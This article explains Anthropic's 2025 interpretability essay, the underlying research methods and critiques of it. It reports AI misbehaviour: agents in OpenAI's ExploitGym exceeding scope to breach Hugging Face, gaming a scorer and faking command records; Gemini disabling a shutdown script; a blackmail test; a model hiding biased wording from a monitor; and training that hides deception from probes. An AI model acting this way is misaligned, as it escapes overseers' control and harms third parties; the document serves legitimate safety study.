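# Anthropic's 2025 Call for Industry-Wide Investment in AI Interpretability

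## What interpretability research is, and where it stood in April 2025

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal computation. On 24 April 2025 Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He urged rival companies, academics and governments to speed up the research, and set Anthropic a goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

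Amodei meant mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to identify the specific internal parts and steps that produce a model's behaviour. He gives much of the credit for it to Chris Olah, who was among the first to attempt a systematic programme of this kind, at Google and then at OpenAI, before he and Amodei left to co-found Anthropic.

Older kinds of interpretability research include building models simple enough for a person to read directly, such as decision trees, and explaining why a large network made one particular decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "mechanistic" for work on how a model solves a whole class of problems. By the paper's demanding standard, researchers understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to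 achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

### Why a trained network is opaque

Nobody writes rules for what a language model does, the way a programmer writes the code that lets a food-delivery app's customers tip the driver. Developers choose the network's general design, the data and the training algorithm. The algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the network predicts text well. Olah says such systems are "grown more than they are built", and Amodei compares the developer to a gardener with a trellis, who decides roughly where a plant grows but not the shape it takes.

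Developers have every parameter of a model and can record every activation, the numbers it computes while processing an input. But they have no guide to what these numbers mean, because training favours accurate predictions rather than a layout that people can follow. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would use simple carries, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect, although they had access to the whole network.

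Explaining a network from its numbers is a kind of reverse engineering. Researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal, but choosing the right parts turned out to be hard.

### Neurons, superposition and features

The neuron, a single unit that combines many inputs into one number, is the obvious part of a network to study first. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studied neurons in image models and found some that matched recognisable things. One was a car detector, which responded when wheel detectors were active below it and other visual signals were consistent with a car. Olah, Amodei and their colleagues turned to language models in 2021. They soon found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, along with a few neurons that represented one word or concept, but most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated things.

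Their explanation was superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In a simplified example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 has no single meaning, since it is part of both "cat" and "chair". Three neurons allow three pairs, but a hundred allow 4,950, and groups of more than two allow far more. Concepts that are active together can interfere with each other. A cat on a chair activates all three neurons, and so does a cat with some bread. The scheme works tolerably well as long as few concepts are active at once.

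In a real network, the combinations are a matter of degree. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from the hypothesis that each concept, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that a network represents extra concepts by using nearly perpendicular directions. If the hypothesis holds, a technique from signal processing can recover the features.

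The technique is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train to split a model's activations into separate features. It takes a list of activations *x* and converts it into a much longer list, with one entry *f*ᵢ for each candidate feature and zeros in place of any negative values. It then tries to rebuild the original: it multiplies each entry by that feature's own direction *d*ᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a copy *x̂*. Training minimises the average of

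$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

over many samples. The first term penalises a poor copy. The second charges for active features at a price λ, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each input with only a few of them. (The length of *d*ᵢ is in the formula because the autoencoder could otherwise escape the charge by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions.) Nobody tells it which concepts to look for.

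In October 2023, Anthropic showed on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, that sparse autoencoders worked on a one-layer toy language model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. The following month, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

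One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another feature was active on mistakes in computer code, including a division by zero and the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Most features did not simply duplicate single neurons. In a random sample, 82 per cent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

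To check the labels, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand activating passages fitted each of four features. Strong activations fitted the labels very well, but weak ones fitted less closely. The bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The team had more trouble checking whether a feature is active every time its concept is present. This matters more for detecting problems in a model, because a detector that misses half the cases can make the model look safer than it is.

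### Circuits: from Dallas to Austin

On 27 March 2025, four weeks before the essay, Anthropic published two papers on how features connect, which a catalogue of features does not show. One set out the method. The other, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used it to look for circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model. A circuit is a chain of connected features that carries out a step of the model's computation.

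"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses as its introductory example the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence in training. Both would produce the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one happened.

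The team first trained a stand-in for the model, in which 30 million features replace the original neurons. They ran the prompt through the stand-in and computed how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final answer. They drew the result as a graph, with features as points and influences as arrows, then pruned the weak connections and grouped related features by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the pruned graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", the word "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both "Texas" and "say a capital" lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so the model reasons in two steps but also partly skips them.

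This describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the team tested by intervening in the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it output answers that were not capitals. Then they took the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed Texas, which changed the answer to Sacramento. That is good evidence for a real intermediate step, because replacing Texas with California would not have had this effect if the model had simply memorised a sentence about Dallas.

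The example is also a favourable one, since Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and present their case studies as successes. Their method does not explain the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words. It is also slow. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, reported that an expert needed several hours to trace a prompt of only tens of words.

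Later work has eased some of these limits, at least for questions about capitals. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group features and recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces how Google's Gemma processes the Dallas prompt, down to the individual attention components that move the information. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a comparable Texas circuit, made of ordinary neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that researchers may have given up on neurons too early.

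### Probes

A probe is a much simpler tool, a classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen concept. To build one for cats, they average the activations recorded while the model processes various texts about cats, which gives a "cat direction". They can then check how closely new activations line up with it. Because researchers choose the concept in advance, they don't have to work out a label afterwards, as they do for the millions of features an autoencoder produces.

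A probe takes little compute, but it is only as good as its examples. If the examples were all about pets, the probe may miss cats in veterinary textbooks. A probe also detects correlation, so it can find information that the model isn't using. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that, when one of Google's Gemma models was given the Dallas prompt, replacing its representation of Texas at the word "Dallas" with that of another state switched the answer to the new state's capital. By layer 25 of 34, Texas was also readable at the last word of the prompt, but replacing it there left the answer at Austin. A probe on that last word would have found Texas without showing where the model used it to produce the answer.

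Templeton and colleagues compared features with probes in a few cases, building each probe from the same handful of examples used to find a feature. They could not interpret the probe directions, most of which failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. Probes are normally built from far more data, so the test put them at a disadvantage, and the team did not claim that it was conclusive. According to Astral Codex Ten, features generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical tasks such as lie detection, and Google DeepMind's own results with sparse autoencoders had been disappointing.

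### Steering: Golden Gate Claude

Steering means turning a feature up or down while the model runs. Researchers fix the feature at a chosen value, regardless of the input, and let the rest of the computation proceed. In the switch from Texas to California, they steered two groups of features at once.

In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a steered version, "Golden Gate Claude", online for 24 hours. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, a blog post of 24 May, asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's announcement of the demonstration, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, stresses that the company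 changed only the model's activations, with no hidden instruction to play a part and no extra training.

Steering showed that the bridge feature influences what the model writes and isn't just a by-product that is active whenever the bridge comes up. Similarly, turning up the code-error feature made the model report an error in correct code, and turning it down made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the fault weren't there.

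Some of the steered features are directly relevant to safety. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it would claim to have done so, although it cannot forget on request. Turning up a feature for honesty made it answer accurately. Turning up a feature for scam emails made it write a scam email it would normally refuse to write, so steering can also undo safety training. The researchers warned against concluding much from the existence of a feature for deception, since a model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel.

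### The field when the essay appeared

By then, many organizations besides Anthropic were doing interpretability research. Amodei named Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies with their own interpretability efforts. The review by Sharkey and colleagues also had authors from Apollo Research, the start-up Goodfire, the non-profit EleutherAI and universities including Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv.

In the essay, Amodei measured progress in features. He wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, and estimated that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The 30 million figure looks generous. It matches the size of the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained, which had room for about 34 million features, but 65 per cent of those never became active on a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), leaving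 about 12 million that did.

The features also covered only part of what the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that an autoencoder would need something like a billion working features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, although several broader features together can sometimes identify such a concept. This matters for a tool meant to find most problems, because a dangerous tendency could well be rare.

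Opinions differed on the state of the field. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", citing the circuits work and early trials in which teams used the tools to look for flaws that colleagues had planted in a model. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten described the same period as one of confusion, when different teams mapped the same model and got different results. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic were more guarded than Amodei. They wrote that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that a search that found nothing should reassure people only modestly.

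Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its published policy on managing catastrophic risk from its models. In 2025 the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Amodei expected examining a model's internals to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4, before deployment. Developers also report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks in a system card, which they publish when they release the model.

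## The essay's argument, step by step

Amodei argues that interpretability needs more people and money soon. Developers can't see why a model does what it does, so they can't rule out that it will deceive them. Good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty, because a deceptive model could behave well while people watch. Looking inside the model would give better evidence, and the tools for doing this are improving. But AI's capabilities are improving faster, so effort has to shift to interpretability before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

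### From opacity to deception

Amodei attributes several risks to the opacity of AI models. The main one is misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developers didn't intend. Because nobody directly designs a model's internal methods, training could produce an ability to deceive people or an inclination to seek power. He doesn't claim that this has happened, but argues that developers who can't read a model's mechanisms can't predict such behaviour and so struggle to rule it out.

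Misuse poses a similar problem. Developers filter what a model will help with, but users have a huge number of possible "jailbreaks" to get past the filters, and developers can discover each one only by trying it. If developers could see inside the model, they might block jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Opacity also keeps AI out of some useful work, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. It also makes judging whether a model might be sentient harder, since developers could accidentally train a model to pretend to be okay.

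Developers can test their models' behaviour, as Anthropic does, but Amodei considers such tests unreliable for detecting deception. He compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The way they answer may tell you something, but a denial is weak evidence. Testing works well for a flaw like bad arithmetic, because a model that can't add can't fake the right answers. Deception can affect the answers themselves, so an honest model and a skilled deceiver might give identical ones, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't separate them. Amodei doesn't call the tests useless, because a clumsy deceiver would still slip up.

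As evidence that interpretability is improving, Amodei writes that in April 2024 researchers could neither trace a model's thoughts nor identify millions of concepts inside it, and that by April 2025 they could do both. He also cites an Anthropic "auditing game", an experiment in which teams searched a model for a planted flaw. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei concedes that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value.

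The argument also depends on the premise that nobody can stop AI progress. Without it, the same facts would support slowing AI down as much as speeding interpretability up. Amodei calls the progress "inexorable" and writes, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that he asserts this without arguing for it, and that it is a convenient belief for the head of an AI company. They have a point. The closest he comes to a defence is a footnote saying that AI's economic value makes a slowdown unlikely even among companies in democratic countries.

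### The race and its dates

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up of a model's internals that would reliably reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He would "bet strongly" on having it within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought powerful AI, his term for systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates hold, people would use these systems for three to nine years without a reliable way to examine them. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

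The gap between the arrival of powerful AI and reliable interpretability could turn out smaller, because "within 10 years" allows for interpretability to succeed in two, and "as soon as 2026" is an early date for powerful AI rather than a firm forecast. Amodei also says that partial progress helps, because every advance lets developers diagnose more problems. He can therefore bet on 2030 to 2035 for the full MRI and still give Anthropic a narrower goal for 2027. Partial progress is worth less, though, if the tools miss the dangerous problems.

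The early dates for powerful AI no longer look eccentric. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could qualify as artificial general intelligence. He was describing his own company's product, and his term differs from Amodei's "powerful AI", but he made the claim within the period Amodei had named.

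Amodei makes three requests. He asks researchers in companies, universities and non-profits to work on interpretability directly, and especially urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He asks governments to make developers disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He doesn't want governments to require the tests, because it isn't yet clear what such a law should demand. He also asks governments to restrict chip exports to China, which he thinks could give democracies a lead of one or two years and let them spend part of it on safety work. On his own dates, even the whole lead would be shorter than the smallest gap between the arrival of powerful AI and reliable interpretability. He considers all three good ideas regardless of the race between interpretability and model intelligence, "with few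 meaningful downsides".

### How the press presented it

Much of the coverage put 2027 in the headline. Gülen's *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025) appeared the day after the essay came out. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic Aims to Demystify AI Black Boxes by 2027* (2025) followed two days later, although its text describes the plan more modestly, as making models "significantly more transparent". ITdaily ran *Brain Scan for AI* with the headline that Amodei "aims to understand AI models by 2027".

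AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025), from 13 May, went further and reported that Amodei was optimistic that "the key to fully deciphering AI will be found within two years". This overstates the essay. Its 2027 goal is to detect most problems in a model, which doesn't require full understanding, just as a doctor can detect most tumours without fully understanding the body. Even the essay's timeline for an AI "MRI", which is also a diagnostic tool, ran to 2035. Among the researchers AFP interviewed, Anh Nguyen of Auburn University kept to the narrower claim, agreeing that interpretability could reliably detect biases and harmful intentions by 2027. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind compared completely understanding AI to fully understanding the human brain.

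Journalists also cited the passage in which Amodei says that people outside the field are "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers don't understand their own creations. The blogger Reece (2025) quoted it on the day of publication and called the essay "fantastic". AFP used it to support an opening line saying that the "greatest human minds" in AI "admit they do not comprehend how digital minds think". ZME Science's *We don’t know how AI works* also mentioned his remarks on the wellbeing of AI systems.

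Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted the passage in June as proof that AI is a black box even to the people who make it. The column also pointed out that Amodei was warning of a serious risk while his company boasted of ever more powerful models. In the statement Axios printed, Anthropic called understanding AI "an urgent issue to solve" but did not respond to that point. Neither AFP nor Axios mentioned the transparency rules or the export controls, so their readers would not have learned that Amodei was asking governments for anything.

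### Interpretability as a held-out test

Amodei compares his MRI for AI to a medical MRI. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working. Similarly, a developer could examine a model, change its training and examine it again. In a footnote, he warns of a way this process could go wrong.

The warning relies on a standard practice in machine learning. Developers train a model on a training set and hold back a separate test set to measure how well it handles examples it hasn't seen. If the test examples leak into training, the model can score well by memorising them, and the score no longer measures ability. Amodei wants developers to treat interpretability like the test set and the usual methods of shaping a model's behaviour, such as training it on people's ratings of its answers, like the training set, so that the check stays independent of the process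 it is checking. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about training production models on what their interpretability tools find.

An example makes the danger clearer. Suppose a developer has a probe whose reading is high when a model is about to deceive someone. The developer could add the reading to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{task loss}+\mu\times\text{probe reading}$$

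Here μ sets how heavily a high probe reading is penalized. Training will push the reading down, which can happen because the model stops deceiving or because it comes to represent deception in a form the probe doesn't detect. Both reduce the penalty equally. If deception also lowers the task loss, for instance by earning credit for work the model hasn't done, hidden deception scores better than honesty. Because the reading ends up low in both cases, the developer can no longer use the probe to tell whether the model is still deceptive.

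The test can also become less reliable when nobody trains on it directly. Suppose a scan misses a deceptive model one time in ten, and a developer's training method always produces deceptive models. If the developer adjusts the training after every failure and scans again, the chance that at least one of twenty models passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, assuming that the misses are independent. The developer then releases the model that passed, which is as deceptive as the others. Amodei says that this happens much more slowly than it would if developers trained on the scan's outputs, but he still advises against using the scan too many times in one production run, though he doesn't give a limit.

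The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because a model in training, unlike a tumour, can adapt to the scanner. The more a developer uses the scans to guide training, the less useful later scans become. Amodei limits his advice to high-stakes production models, which leaves researchers free to try the riskier methods in experiments.

### The missing "smoking gun"

Amodei believes nobody can slow AI down unless "truly compelling evidence" of the dangers of autonomous AI emerges, which he thinks would make a slowdown "just barely possible". In April 2025 he did not believe such evidence existed, and he thought interpretability was the most likely way to get it. On this argument, interpretability is politically as well as technically useful, because it could persuade people who find the theoretical case for deceptive AI laughable.

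He writes that many experiments, a lot of them Anthropic's, had shown models lying when researchers guided their training "in a somewhat artificial way". In real use, models had also done something like cheating on tests, which he considered "more degenerate than it is dangerous". But nobody had shown dangerous behaviour emerging more naturally, or a general intent to deceive people in order to gain power over the world.

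Within days, a post on LessWrong objected that people had already seen deception in the real world. It cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which had a reputation for gaming their tasks and lying to users about it, and called "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, an obvious case of power-seeking. The objection is strong against the main text, where Amodei writes that "we've never seen any solid evidence" of deception and power-seeking in "truly real-world scenarios". It is weaker against the footnote, where he already accepts the cheating and asks for evidence of something worse. In a case from the following weeks, Claude 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer, but this was not a real-world scenario in his sense because it happened in a safety test built on fictional emails. Even so, Axios reported that Anthropic could not fully explain why Claude did it.

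In a 2026 essay, Amodei calls the evidence of AI's risks "undeniable". His leading example, the threat that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview posed to cybersecurity, is evidence of what a model can do, not of what it is inclined to do. He writes that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind".

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

An incident in July 2026 came closer to the evidence Amodei had in mind. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software, on AI agents it meant to keep isolated. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 have never been solved by any model. About 1,200 agents left one another notes in Artifactory, a service OpenAI had provided for installing software, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July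 they broke into parts of its production systems.

OpenAI learned of this through ordinary security work. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI's agents as the cause. In its technical report, OpenAI says a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that the two companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June an alert led its staff to an improvised message board in an ExploitGym run, and they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

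The evidence about the agents' reasons came from text. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. The transcripts include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. One agent wrote, "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

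Interpretability played no evident part. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so METR's team could not run it or record its activations. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and outputs from past training, and found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. Its main remedy for spotting such behaviour is also to monitor chains of thought. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

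The incident meets part of Amodei's standard, because nobody had built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour and the harm to another company was real. But the agents were trying to beat a test, not to gain power over the world. They tried to deceive the automated scorer, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". OpenAI stopped all work on the research model on 25 July and, according to Axios, slowed its most advanced training while it improved security. A brief slowdown at one company is much less than Amodei had in mind, but it followed evidence of danger that did not come from interpretability.

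One case can't refute a claim about what is most likely, and this one depended on agents that were unusually frank in writing. They were much less frank elsewhere, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while another ran in its place. The fakes that METR found were small tests, but they support Amodei's view that outward behaviour can mislead. The agents made little effort to disguise their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but suggests one reason may be that OpenAI tries not to train on them. If so, the incident supports the advice about held-out tests, applied here to written reasoning instead of activations.

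The agents' text also left some questions open. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the tasks. METR had so much material that it relied on other AI agents to analyse it, and it could not rule out that those agents had misled it. Outsiders can see even less, because OpenAI limited METR to publishing thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and a critic complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the company's own report has almost none.

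Investigators would have had a much harder time if the agents had left their reasons out of their written reasoning. Google DeepMind is already using interpretability tools to look for differences between the reasoning a model gives and its internal state, Axios reported in September 2026. The same article quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. He wrote that checking models for misalignment was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as interpretability.

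## Objections that interpretability cannot be made reliable

In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied to Amodei's essay in a personal capacity. He argued that no current method would give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, but he still wanted the research to continue. In another reply that month, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that mechanistic interpretability is based on a mistaken view of neural networks and should get fewer resources.

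### How high Nanda sets the bar

Nanda used to think that only looking inside a model could settle whether it was honest, because its internal computation seems much harder to fake than its answers. He now thinks this argument applies a double standard, because people who make it focus on the deep flaws of behavioural testing and assume that interpretability has none as serious.

He first wrote the piece to rebut the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path to detecting deception. After reading Amodei's essay more closely, he accepted that it doesn't explicitly say this. He edited the framing and apologised, but stood by his argument, which also counts against the weaker claim that interpretability is a realistic path to high reliability.

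Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect "most" problems. A scan that caught nine in ten deceptive models could meet that goal while missing a hundred times as many as Nanda's figure allows, so Anthropic could reach its goal even if Nanda is right. Nanda's argument is a stronger objection to the "MRI for AI", which Amodei expects to work reliably on very capable systems.

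### Missed features and messy heuristics

Nanda argues that interpretability tools miss things and that researchers misread some of what they find. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post from late 2025 by an OpenAI researcher, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. But it concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think up, so the field has to use weaker ones. One kind of test replaces a model's activations with those predicted from a written explanation of its features, then checks whether the model performs as well as before.

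Explanations are getting simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention components, each with 64 channels. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models to be easier to interpret, so they can't yet do the same for a model already in use.

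Nanda gave an example of misreading in a July 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit looked thorough because the model also gave train directions to Rome. Later work suggested that the edit had drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". A developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge this way may only suppress it, which would leave it easier to recover.

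Nanda also expects models to contain a long tail of messy heuristics. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model looks up the fact, but it may also lean towards basketball because the word "Jordan" appears or basketball is a common sport. A complete explanation would have to cover all of these influences. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner part of a model's structure. If so, the long tail is a serious obstacle to understanding a model completely, but a lesser one to finding deception.

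### No answer key for deception

Researchers can't easily tell whether an explanation is right, because they have no independent record of what a model is doing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) later examined this problem for deception detectors. It defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. It argues that researchers don't have enough examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to measure how well a detector works.

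A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical would help to show which explanation is right.

The same doubt arises with a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have planned the concealment, or it might just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Until researchers know which, they can't say whether a detector that flags the model is right.

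Staged examples of lying may not be real lies. A model that lies after researchers put it in a fictional scenario may be playing a part, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so that an apparent lie is an honest answer. Researchers can also label examples using a model's chain of thought, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones.

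Many of these difficulties also apply to behavioural methods, such as asking a model whether it has just lied. The paper therefore supports Nanda's complaint about a double standard, but it gives no reason to prefer behavioural tests. The difficulties also make any claim of 99.9 per cent reliability hard to check, because a test set with doubtful labels can't confirm it.

### Why a clean scan proves little

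Finding deception in a model is easier than ruling it out, because researchers need only one convincing mechanism to show that it exists, but have to exclude every mechanism they might have overlooked to show that it doesn't. Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90 per cent, 99 per cent or 99.99 per cent of a model to rule it out.

A reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever the rest might hide. Nanda thought this might work under a stricter definition of understanding than researchers use today. But he worried that their reconstructions could carry over computation they hadn't noticed, and that many heuristics that each make sense could together produce something unexpected. His main doubt was whether anyone could understand that much of a model.

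He adds that a smart model could learn to arrange its computation so that particular tools can't read it. This is the most speculative of his reasons, and he grants that it may be harder than faking answers. But training against a detector can produce the same result even if the model isn't scheming.

A common reply to the sceptics is that a diagnosis need not explain the whole model. This works when a scan finds a problem, but less well when a scan finds nothing and a developer wants to treat the model as safe, because the developer must then prove a negative. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that answering even one question perfectly requires understanding the whole model in detail, since a researcher must show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. This objection does not defeat Amodei's goal of detecting most problems, but a clean scan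 would make a problem less likely without ruling it out.

Nanda calls his forecast an inside view and says he isn't very confident in it. He also limits it to research done by people, because he doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might discover.

### One layer among several

Nanda concludes that interpretability deserves investment as one layer of defence. A probe that uses little compute could monitor every conversation and, when it detected something suspicious, trigger a check that uses more, such as having another model read the chain of thought. Interpretability can help even if it is no more accurate than the other layers, provided that it makes different mistakes. For example, if a scan and a behavioural test each miss one deceptive model in ten, together they miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they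 miss the same models.

An interviewer from 80,000 Hours asked Nanda about an experiment in which a probe had apparently detected harmful intentions 99.9 per cent of the time. He said that this was technically true but that people would probably be more impressed than they should be. The probe detected that a model recognised a user's request as harmful, even when a jailbreak had got it to help, but didn't show what the model itself intended. People had also had little chance to attack such probes in the way they attack a model's refusals. Nanda remained enthusiastic about probes because they need so little compute that they can run all the time.

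In the same interview he warned listeners not to conclude that they should "massively scale down" investment. He had previously thought interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thought it had a high chance of being a medium one.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering in favour of work it could test on practical tasks, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's written account, says that its members no longer think methods using a model's internals are inherently more rigorous.

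One of its examples is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through maths problems, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team started with the simplest method, reading the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. As in the Hugging Face incident, reading the chain of thought worked because it was informative.

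### Are models too complex to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to the method itself. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts together produce behaviour that no part shows alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the next. A model of similar complexity may not have a reasoning process that people can follow step by step.

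One industry reply is that complexity doesn't rule out understanding. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that biologists understand living things at several levels, and that AI researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can record everything inside a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, changing one part at a time. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in optimism.

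Christopher Potts of Stanford University makes a similar comparison in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which he wrote for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than organisms, and that biologists don't seem daunted by their harder task. He treats the sceptics' view as a "call to action" to look for better methods if current ones fail.

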